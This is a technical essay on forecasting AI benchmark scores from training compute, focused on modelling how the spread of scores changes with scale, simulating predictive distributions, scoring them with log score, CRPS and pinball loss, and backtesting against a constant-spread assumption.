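*AI Cartography* comes closest to measuring how spread changes with scale, though it measures scale by parameter count, not training compute. It covers more than 4,000 models on the same six benchmarks and divides the variance in their scores among four characteristics. In the simplest version of the analysis, the benchmark accounts for 43% of the variance, since some tests are much harder than others. The contributor (roughly, the account that submitted the model) accounts for 9%, architecture for 4% and deployment type, such as chat or merged, for 2%. Combinations of these and an unexplained remainder make up the rest.

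The fuller version adds model size:

score = μ + βx + Σ(u + vx) + ε,

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions. Each benchmark, contributor, architecture, deployment type and most of their combinations has its own starting level u and its own change in slope v. The reliability of the average slope is

β² / (β² + variance of all the v's),

which comes to 0.53. This is equivalent to the earlier finding that the standard deviation of the slopes is 94.4% of their average.

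The earlier formula for developers with different slopes also gives the variance among models of size x if we replace z with x and, in the main version of the model, set the correlation between the u's and v's to zero. To get the spread on a single benchmark, we leave out the terms that depend only on the benchmark, because they are the same for every model tested on it. The paper's variance estimates then imply the following standard deviations, in percentage points.

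| Parameters | SD among contributors' effects | SD among all models on an average benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.3 | 9 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 12 |
| 70 billion | 8.1 | 18 |

The paper concludes that the gap between contributors widens significantly with scale, but part of this apparent pattern comes from assuming that the u's and v's are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, the spread has to be smallest where x is zero, and x is zero at 1 billion parameters only because the researchers counted in billions. If they had counted in tens of billions and made the same assumption, the minimum would have been at 10 billion.

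The paper also reports a version that estimates the correlations, with contributor variances of 10.75 for the starting levels and 38.53 for the slopes. With those values, whatever the correlation, the spread between contributors is smallest somewhere below 3.4 billion parameters and grows above that. So the widening among larger models doesn't depend on measuring size in billions. However, this version gave a singular fit, a sign that the data couldn't support so many correlations, and the researchers relied on the simpler one.

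A more serious objection is that these are raw scores, not logits. The average slope is about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters, or 20 points between 1 and 70 billion. If the typical score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 over that range, the factor p(1−p) grows from 0.09 to 0.21, so a constant spread in logits would multiply the spread in scores by 2.3. The standard deviation for all models in the table only doubles, so the spread in logits could be flat or even shrinking.

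Comparing models by parameter count instead of compute also adds spread that compute would explain. Llama 3-8B is only slightly larger than Llama 2-7B, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion and used more than eight times as much compute. At a slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, this predicts a gain of about 0.7 logits. In the table, that gain appears as a difference between models of similar size, while an analysis by compute would include it in the centre.

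*AI Cartography* contrasts the reliability of 0.53 with one of 0.97 for a "general factor", the ability that all six benchmarks have in common. The two figures measure different things, and the paper warns that they aren't directly exchangeable. The 0.97 comes from refitting the statistical model to hundreds of random samples of questions and checking how much the slope changed. In the published code for that analysis, contributors have different starting levels but share one slope. The 0.97 therefore shows that the average slope hardly depends on which questions are sampled, not that different contributors' models gain equally in general ability from size.

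Ranking models by the general factor, a measure of general ability, instead of by average score left only one model from the original top 1% in the top 1%, but kept about 90% of the top tenth in the top tenth. The models that determine a very high quantile of the scores may therefore owe their position more to narrow tuning or noise than to unusual general ability.

### Mathematics and science scores at the same compute

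Epoch AI tested models on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 and listed their training compute. Accuracy on both tests rises with compute, but the MATH scores are more scattered, as seven models tested on both illustrate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH Level 5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10²³ | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.23 | 0.35 |
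| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.45 | 0.51 |

These scores have a standard deviation around a straight line in z of 0.097 on MATH and 0.059 on GPQA. By that measure, MATH is about 60% noisier. In logits, after correcting GPQA for guessing, the standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.56 for MATH and 0.53 for GPQA.

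Seven models are too few for either comparison to be decisive. The GPQA figure in logits also contains a lot of measurement noise, because several of the models score barely above chance. For Llama 3-8B, Epoch AI gives a standard deviation of 0.04 on a score only 0.05 above the guessing rate. Removing that noise would probably leave MATH with the wider spread in logits too.

Pairs of closely related models support this. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B came out three months apart with the same estimated compute, and the newer one is 0.82 logits better on MATH but only 0.55 better on GPQA. The difference is larger for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Between its May and September 2024 versions, its MATH score rose from 0.23 to 0.58, a gain of 1.5 logits, while its GPQA score rose from 0.41 to 0.49, a gain of 0.55 logits after correction. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for either version, but an update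 less than five months later is unlikely to have involved a much larger pretraining run.

The later stages of training seem to affect mathematics scores more than science scores. This is consistent with the large gap Zhang and colleagues found on MATH between pretrained models and the boundary. When they fitted boundaries to frontier models, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, while MATH Level 5 scores showed no gain. In *AI Cartography*, the part of MATH performance that general ability doesn't explain barely depends on model size but depends reliably on how developers tuned the model. A spread coefficient estimated on one of these benchmarks may therefore not apply to the other.

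### Could anyone estimate the spread coefficient now?

There appears to be no published estimate of γ for benchmark scores and training compute, but the data needed to make one are public. Mertens and colleagues released their dataset and code. In ideal conditions, the dataset should be large enough to detect a 15% change in spread per tenfold increase in compute, even with only one entry per base model. An analyst would need to recalculate the compute of mixture-of-experts models, allow the centre's trend to be nonlinear, and check whether the result holds without Nvidia's models.

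Zhang and colleagues have released Proteus-2k, and changing the quantile level in their method from 0.98 to 0.50 or 0.10 would give the missing quantiles. Most of their entries are versions of popular base models, so this would mainly measure the spread that fine-tuning creates.

The published numbers give a rough estimate of the spread at one level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a recent model from a small developer a typical logit of −1.47 on MMLU-Pro, or a corrected score of 0.19. The 0.98 boundary from Zhang and colleagues is 0.56, which becomes 0.51 after correction, or a logit of 0.06. Dividing the difference between the logits, 1.53, by 2.05 gives a standard deviation of about 0.75. This falls between the 0.5 for main developers and the 0.9 for everyone, but it is only a consistency check, because the two samples differ and not every model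 below the boundary comes from a small developer. Repeating the calculation at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP would give a first, crude value of γ.

Newer statistical models of scaling could help with the weaknesses of single benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) explains benchmark scores through underlying capabilities and lets the relationship with scale differ between model families. This keeps some systematic variation out of the residual spread. Estimating γ would still require an equation in which the remaining variance of a capability depends on compute.

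| Study | Population | Units | What it measured | Implication for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, including 122 from ten main developers | Logit of corrected MMLU-Pro score, against compute | Centre, developer and period effects, residual variation | SD of about 0.5 among main developers, direction unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thousands of open models, many with shared base models | Raw scores on six benchmarks, against compute | The 0.98 quantile and its coverage over time | Upper edge fairly stable on four tests and rising on MATH at high compute, with no lower quantile to compare |
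| *AI Cartography* | More than 4,000 leaderboard models | Raw scores on six benchmarks, against parameters | Variance in starting levels and slopes | Wider in raw scores for larger models, possibly constant in logits |
| Epoch AI | Leading open and closed models, mostly from 2023 and 2024 | Raw scores on two benchmarks, against compute | Accuracy and training compute of each model | More scatter on MATH than on GPQA in raw scores, too few models to show a trend |

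## Making a forecast with a changing spread and scoring it

A forecast that includes the spread is a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible score. The fitted σ accounts for most, but not all, of the distribution's width. Checking the forecast against later models requires more than measuring how far the central prediction missed.

### Why forecasts miss

Even a forecaster who knew α, β, δ and γ exactly couldn't predict one model's score exactly, because models trained with equal compute get different scores. The parameter σ describes this scatter, and more data doesn't reduce it. The coefficients are also uncertain because they are estimated from a limited number of models. That uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and grows as the forecast moves further from the data. The curve may also have the wrong shape, and then both the prediction and its stated uncertainty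 can be wrong.

People often report only the uncertainty in the coefficients, estimated by refitting the curve to resampled data. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, warn that the resulting range is too narrow for a new observation, because it leaves out the scatter of observations around the curve and any systematic error in the curve itself.

They fitted a standard formula for text-prediction loss to five published sets of language-model runs. In three of the five, the typical error when extrapolating from runs that used less compute to the tenth that used the most was at least 50% larger than the error of a fit to all the data.

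The fitted curve can be very uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four existing sets of training runs, fitted a loss curve to each by the usual method, and searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves gave estimates of the compute needed for the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of this range arises because the usual method stops short of the best fit, but on synthetic data even fits within 1% of the best differed by a factor of about 75. At the running example's slope of 0.8, a factor of 14 in compute corresponds to 0.9 logits, almost two standard deviations of scatter. This comparison is rough because benchmark curves may be more or less ambiguous than loss curves.

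We can include this doubt by averaging the forecasts from several plausible curves. The running example predicts a mean logit of 1.1 at z = 26, a score of 0.75. If the slope above 10²⁴ FLOP were 0.47, as Mertens and colleagues estimated for the main developers' larger models, the mean logit would be 0.44 and the score 0.61. If we weight the two curves equally and keep σ at 0.5, the chance of a score below 0.50 rises from 1.4% to 10%, and the chance of one above 0.90 falls from 1.4% to 0.7%. Doubt about the curve therefore doesn't always make very high scores more likely.

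### Simulating a future score

The scatter and the uncertainty in the coefficients are easiest to combine by simulation:

1. Draw a set of values for α, β, δ and γ from their estimated joint distribution, or take a set from one round of the bootstrap over base models.
2. Calculate μ and σ at the future model's compute. If that compute is uncertain, draw it as well.
3. Draw a logit from a normal distribution with that μ and σ, and convert it to a score.
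4. Repeat this many thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated scores give a 90% interval, and the share above a threshold gives the chance of exceeding it.

Suppose we have invented data on 60 independent models, centred on z = 24 with a standard deviation of 0.95 in z, and the fit gives σ = 0.5 and γ = 0. At z = 26, the standard error is about 0.15 for μ and 0.21 for log σ. The 95% interval for σ runs from 0.33 to 0.76, and these limits are almost exactly the values of σ that γ = −0.2 and γ = 0.2 would give.

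If we treat the coefficients as exact, the 90% interval for the score is 0.57–0.87 and the chance of exceeding 0.90 is 1.4%. When we include their uncertainty, the interval widens slightly to 0.55–0.88, but the chance of exceeding 0.90 rises to about 2.4%. Draws with a large σ contribute most of that increase. For very rare events, calculating the exact tail probability for each draw and averaging the results is more accurate than counting simulated scores.

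*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* uses nearly the same procedure. It draws the coefficients, then the underlying ability of a model family, then a score from a beta distribution. The test models, such as Llama 3-70B and Qwen2-72B, were larger than the models from the same families used in the fit. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the observed score. The width of the intervals came mainly from scatter, not from uncertainty in the coefficients. But each benchmark has a single precision φ, so the spread changes with compute only through the mean.

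Passing only a central value from one stage of a forecast to the next loses some of the uncertainty. *TinyCast* (2026) describes a time-series forecasting model that predicts in blocks and uses the median of each block as the input for the next. Its intervals therefore don't widen as they should, and its 80% intervals contained only 68% of outcomes.

### Spread far outside the data

Extrapolating a straight line for log σ is risky because σ then grows or shrinks exponentially. An estimate of γ = 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 is compatible with a true value of 0.4. With γ = 0.4, σ would rise from 0.5 logits at 10²⁴ FLOP to 2.5 at 10²⁸, where the 90% interval would run from 0.20 to 0.999 around a median of 0.94. With γ = −0.4, σ would fall to 0.10 at 10²⁸ and the interval would be 0.93–0.95. Neither result is believable four powers of ten beyond the centre of the data, but the simulation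 will include draws like these if they are consistent with the data.

Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, raises the same concern about the logarithmic link and describes an alternative, which is log σ when σ is at most 1 and σ − 1 when it is larger. Above 1, the spread therefore rises in a straight line and more slowly than under the logarithmic link. With γ = 0.4, σ would be 1.9 at 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 2.5. The switch at 1 is arbitrary, so it would make sense to divide σ by the largest spread seen in the data before applying the link. The new link doesn't stop σ from collapsing when γ is negative, so a lower limit is also needed. A more cautious forecaster could hold σ constant beyond the largest models in the data.

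### Exceptional models

The running example at z = 26 shows why the spread matters most in the tail. The median score is 0.75 in every row of this table, and we treat the coefficients as exact.

| γ | 90% interval | Chance that one model exceeds 0.90 | Typical best of 20 | Chance that the best of 20 exceeds 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.05% | 0.85 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.57–0.87 | 1.4% | 0.88 | 25% |
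| 0.2 | 0.47–0.91 | 7.1% | 0.92 | 77% |

The last two columns treat the n models as independent. The best of them scores below x only if all n do, so if F(x) is the chance that one model scores below x, the chance that the best one does is F(x)ⁿ. The median best score is therefore the x at which F(x) = 0.5^(1/n). For n = 20, this is the 0.966 quantile, which lies 1.82 standard deviations above the mean logit.

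The best score depends on the number of models as well as the spread. With γ = 0, the typical best score is 0.84 for five models, 0.88 for 20 and 0.91 for 100. It would take about 210 models with γ = 0 to match the 0.92 that 20 models typically reach with γ = 0.2. The best score could therefore rise because more developers are training at that scale, even if the typical model and the spread have not changed.

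Twenty versions of one base model share that model's strengths and weaknesses, so they don't count as 20 independent attempts. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.4 between base models and 0.3 between versions, the total is still 0.5, but the best of 20 versions typically scores only 0.84. Its chance of exceeding 0.90 is about 11%, compared with 25% for the best of 20 independent attempts. A simulation should draw one value for the base model and then 20 for the versions, using the same coefficients for all 20.

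The shape of the distribution matters more as the threshold gets higher. Suppose γ = 0 and we replace the normal distribution with a t distribution that has four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The chance that one model exceeds 0.90 rises only from 1.4% to 1.8%, but the chance that it exceeds 0.95 rises from 0.01% to 0.3%. No benchmark has enough large models to show which tail is right. Both distributions are wrong if outcomes fall into two groups, as they do in some of the repeated training runs.

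### Scoring the probabilities

A typical miss in percentage points is not enough to judge a predictive distribution, since all three forecasts in the table have the same median. We need a score that rewards a forecast for being both sharp and well calibrated. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so lower is better. For a normal forecast it equals

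log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + 0.92,

which is one model's contribution to the likelihood with the sign reversed. It punishes an overconfident miss severely.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's whole cumulative distribution F with the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a forecast that gives a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. It is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. The pinball loss itself, which quantile regression minimises, is useful for judging one quantile, such as the upper end of an interval.

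The next table scores the same three forecasts in logits, first for a model that scores 0.75 and then for one that scores 0.90.

| γ | Log score, 0.75 | Log score, 0.90 | CRPS, 0.75 | CRPS, 0.90 | Pinball loss of 0.95 quantile, 0.75 | Pinball loss of 0.95 quantile, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.17 | 5.18 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 2.63 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
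| 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.71 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The narrow forecast does better on every measure when the model scores 0.75, and the wide one does better when the model scores 0.90. We therefore can't tell from a single outcome which spread was right.

Even an average over many models may not reveal that a forecaster wrongly assumed a constant spread if we use the wrong measure. Suppose the true γ is 0.2 and a forecaster assumes a constant σ of 0.5. At z = 26, this forecaster puts the chance of a score above 0.90 at 1.4% when it is really 7.1%, but the average CRPS is only 3% worse than that of the correct forecast. The average log score is worse by 0.21 per model, a much clearer difference. Differences in log score also stay the same when we change from logits to raw scores, because the change adds the same amount to every forecast's result, while the CRPS can rank forecasts differently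 in different units. However, one contaminated or badly tested model can decide a comparison based on the log score.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. In the same example, the constant-spread forecaster's 90% intervals would contain only about 73% of models at z = 26. With 20 models, that is about 15 inside instead of 18, which is at best weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Coverage isn't a proper score, because a forecaster can reach 90% by giving an extremely wide interval nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the rest of the time. It is better used as a check alongside the others, calculated separately for each range of compute.

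### A backtest against a constant spread

A backtest makes forecasts from old data and scores them on what came later. To test whether a changing spread helps, it could work like this:

1. Choose a date and a level of compute. Fit only to models released before that date with less than that compute, and test on later, larger ones. Keep all versions of a base model on the same side.
2. Fit one forecast with γ = 0 and another with γ free, using the same curve for the centre in both. Otherwise the two spreads will give the models different weights, and a better centre could be mistaken for a better spread.
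3. Simulate a predictive distribution for each test model, then record its log score, its CRPS and whether each interval contained the result.
4. Move the date and the compute level forward and repeat.
5. Average the differences between the two forecasts, and resample whole base models to see how uncertain that average is.

The biggest obstacle is the small number of test models. In the example above, the correct forecast's log score is better by 0.21 per model on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.87 across models. A backtest would need about 130 independent models trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. Far fewer models at that scale have reliable compute estimates.

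Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, because the coefficients and the curve become less certain. In any one backtest, the models furthest ahead are also the largest, so their larger errors could be mistaken for greater variation among large models. Comparing forecasts that reach equally far from different starting points separates the two explanations. If forecasts from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP and from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP have errors of the same size, the growth in error with distance isn't evidence that scatter grows with compute. This comparison is imperfect because the later fits have more data.

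Bryant and Liu set the interval's width from a backtest, using a method called conformal prediction. They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the smallest 40%, and record its errors on all the larger runs. They repeat this, moving the cutoff up by 5% at a time until it passes 85%, and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the collected errors. For benchmarks, the method would collect errors in logits and add that 90% range to the prediction. It doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed, and they include any poor predictions the curve made in the backtest.

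But the method pools errors from all scales, so the interval has the same width everywhere. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that conformal intervals guarantee coverage only on average, not for a particular input or beyond the range of the data. Suppose γ = 0.2 and equal numbers of models lie at z = 22, 24 and 26. An interval of constant width in logits that contains 90% of them overall would contain 99% of the smallest models, 93% of the middle ones and 78% of the largest.

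Fitting a σ that varies doesn't guarantee a better forecast. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), which concerns computer models of materials, notes that a learned spread can rank errors correctly and still be too narrow beyond the data it was fitted to. Similarly, a positive γ could give the widest intervals to the models with the largest misses, but those intervals could still be too narrow.

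### Existing backtests

Published backtests of benchmark forecasts have mostly measured the size of the errors. An early example, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which David Owen published as a paper in 2024, covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. It fitted S-shaped curves to the smaller models and used them to predict average performance on large collections of tasks at ten times more compute, with a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points. If those errors were normal and centred on zero, their standard deviation would be about 7.5 points, or 0.3 logits near a score of 50%.

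Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but the distribution had a heavy tail, with far larger errors on some tasks. Epoch AI also found that errors grew gradually with distance, but didn't separate the effect of distance from that of size. These results are now dated because the models predate reasoning training.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, removed the differences between developers by using one training recipe. They trained 16 small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. The predictions were within about 2 percentage points on four tasks, including MMLU, but the average error on the other four was 6.9 points.

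Bhagia and colleagues' largest errors were on ARC Challenge, where they predicted 51.5% and 52.7% but the models scored 61.9% and 63.8%. Both predictions were too low by more than ten times the standard deviation that Madaan and colleagues found between seeds on that test. The curve was wrong, and a better estimate of the scatter would not have helped. However, Bhagia and colleagues note that scores on the badly predicted tasks often varied more between neighbouring checkpoints, so noise may have contributed to the error in the curve.

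Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the frontier on 38 models. They fitted each method to the oldest quarter of the models and tested it on the next quarter, then added that quarter to the fit and repeated. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, averaged over six benchmarks. Some methods first predict a measure of general ability, either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component of its scores on several benchmarks.

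| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Few models counted as frontier, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The errors are also averages, with no check on whether errors were larger at high compute.

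Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Epoch AI has since reported the best results by the end of 2025, along with the median predictions from a survey that 421 people took about a year earlier. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests machine learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts. The statistical forecasts shown for the first two assume the best available tools and prompts, while the one for RE-Bench assumes little effort to improve them.

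| Benchmark | Statistical forecast | Median human forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical forecast was 0.46 logits too high on SWE-bench Verified and 0.85 too low on Cybench. It was also far too low on RE-Bench, where the survey's median was almost exactly right. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models and might be too conservative. Three results can't show whether a spread was well chosen, especially as the published intervals were for the date of reaching a score, not for the score on a given date. The 95% interval for RE-Bench to reach 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The result falls near the early end, but an interval of almost eight years is a weak test of the spread.

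Part of the spread on such benchmarks comes from the set-up used to run the model rather than from training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62% with the best publicly known set-up, a difference of 1.2 logits. A forecast of the best published score therefore has to account for the selection of the best set-up as well as the best model.

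Zhang and colleagues come closest to scoring a distribution, because they measured the pinball loss of their 0.98 quantile on later models. This loss was about 21% lower for an S-shaped boundary than for a flat one that ignored compute. They tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they didn't extrapolate. A rising centre could also account for the whole gain. Comparing the S-shaped boundary with the 0.98 quantile of a constant-spread model instead would test γ.

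A forecaster can predict a model's benchmark score more accurately once the model has scores on other benchmarks. In a separate comparison, Pimpale and colleagues had a typical error for all models of 0.068 when they predicted one benchmark from the others and 0.102 when they predicted it from compute. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that 80% intervals for missing scores narrowed as scores from more models on the same benchmark became available. Neither result helps much in forecasting the scores of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

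### Uncertainty in scaling laws and shop sales

Work on loss curves has gone further in forecasting whole distributions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, start from the problem that a flat stretch of curve can mean either that progress has ended or that it hasn't begun. A Bayesian forecast can give some probability to both possibilities, whereas a single best-fitting curve can represent only one.

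They trained a neural network on an unlimited supply of artificial curves, some with sudden changes of slope and some that temporarily got worse. Given the start of a real curve, the network predicts a distribution for the rest. In their tests, its uncertainty estimates were better than those from standard Bayesian fits of fixed formulas, most clearly when there was little data.

This approach mainly models uncertainty about the curve. The artificial curves include random noise, but the noise has the same distribution at every scale. The training also excludes most curves whose slope changes after the last observation, because such a change can't be predicted from the data. We therefore can't expect the network's intervals to cover a surprise like the arrival of reasoning models.

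In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) use simulation instead. They predict the missing training curves of larger models many times, fit a scaling law to each simulated set, and average the coefficients. Their scaling law also has the same error variance at every level of compute.

The clearest test of GAMLSS as a forecasting tool used shop sales. Entrants in the M5 competition had to forecast nine quantiles of sales for Walmart products, and most used methods that model only one parameter of the distribution. Ziel fitted GAMLSS models to about 30,000 combinations of product and store, using seven distributions for the sales counts. He then compared the models' average pinball loss with that of ARIMA, the best of the competition's standard benchmarks.

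| Model | Improvement over ARIMA |
|---|---|
| Poisson (one parameter) | 8.1% |
| Negative binomial (location and scale) | 8.4% |
| Waring (two parameters) | −3.8% |
| Best distribution for each group of products | 10.5% |

The negative binomial, which models the spread separately, was barely better than the Poisson, whose variance always equals its mean. Two of the two-parameter distributions were worse than ARIMA. Choosing the distribution to suit each group of products helped more than adding an equation for the spread. These results suggest that a sensible link between mean and spread can capture most of the benefit of modelling the spread, much as the factor μ(1−μ) does in beta regression. They don't test against a constant spread, because the Poisson's spread already rises with its mean.

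Ziel also warns that the spread is easier to overfit than the centre, because errors in the fitted mean add to the variance's own sampling error. Ziel therefore expects well-regularised models to have simpler equations for the spread than for the centre. The M5 models were fitted to years of daily sales, while an AI forecaster may have data on only a few dozen large models.

### The case for a constant spread

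With so little data, assuming a constant spread can give a better forecast even when the spread does change. Two powers of ten in compute beyond the centre of the data, assuming γ = 0 makes an error of 2γ in log σ, while estimating γ makes an error of about twice its standard error. Estimating γ therefore helps on average only if the true γ is larger than its standard error. For the 60 frontier models in the upper half of the compute range, the standard error was 0.16, so it would be better to ignore a rise in spread of less than about 17% per tenfold increase in compute. For the 211 base models in the MIT data, the limit is about 5%.

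A forecaster can also keep the spread constant but estimate it only from the largest available models. If γ = 0.2, the spread is 0.61 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.75 at 10²⁶. Using 0.61 for the forecast at 10²⁶ removes almost four-fifths of the loss in log score from using 0.50, the spread at 10²⁴. This method is probably the strongest alternative to a location-scale model, and a backtest should include it. But it needs enough large models to estimate their spread, and the estimate becomes outdated as compute grows.

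Assuming a constant spread is not a neutral default, because a spread that is constant in one unit can vary in another. The assumption also lowers the score more when the true spread grows with compute than when it shrinks. At z = 26, a forecaster who assumes σ = 0.5 loses 0.21 in average log score if the true γ is 0.2, but only 0.12 if it is −0.2.

A forecaster can compromise between these positions by estimating γ but pulling it toward zero. Suppose that, before seeing the data, we give γ a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. An estimate of 0.2 from the 60 frontier models would shrink to about 0.09, while the same estimate from the 211 base models would shrink only to 0.18. With γ = 0.09, the chance that one model exceeds 0.90 at z = 26 is about 3.4%.
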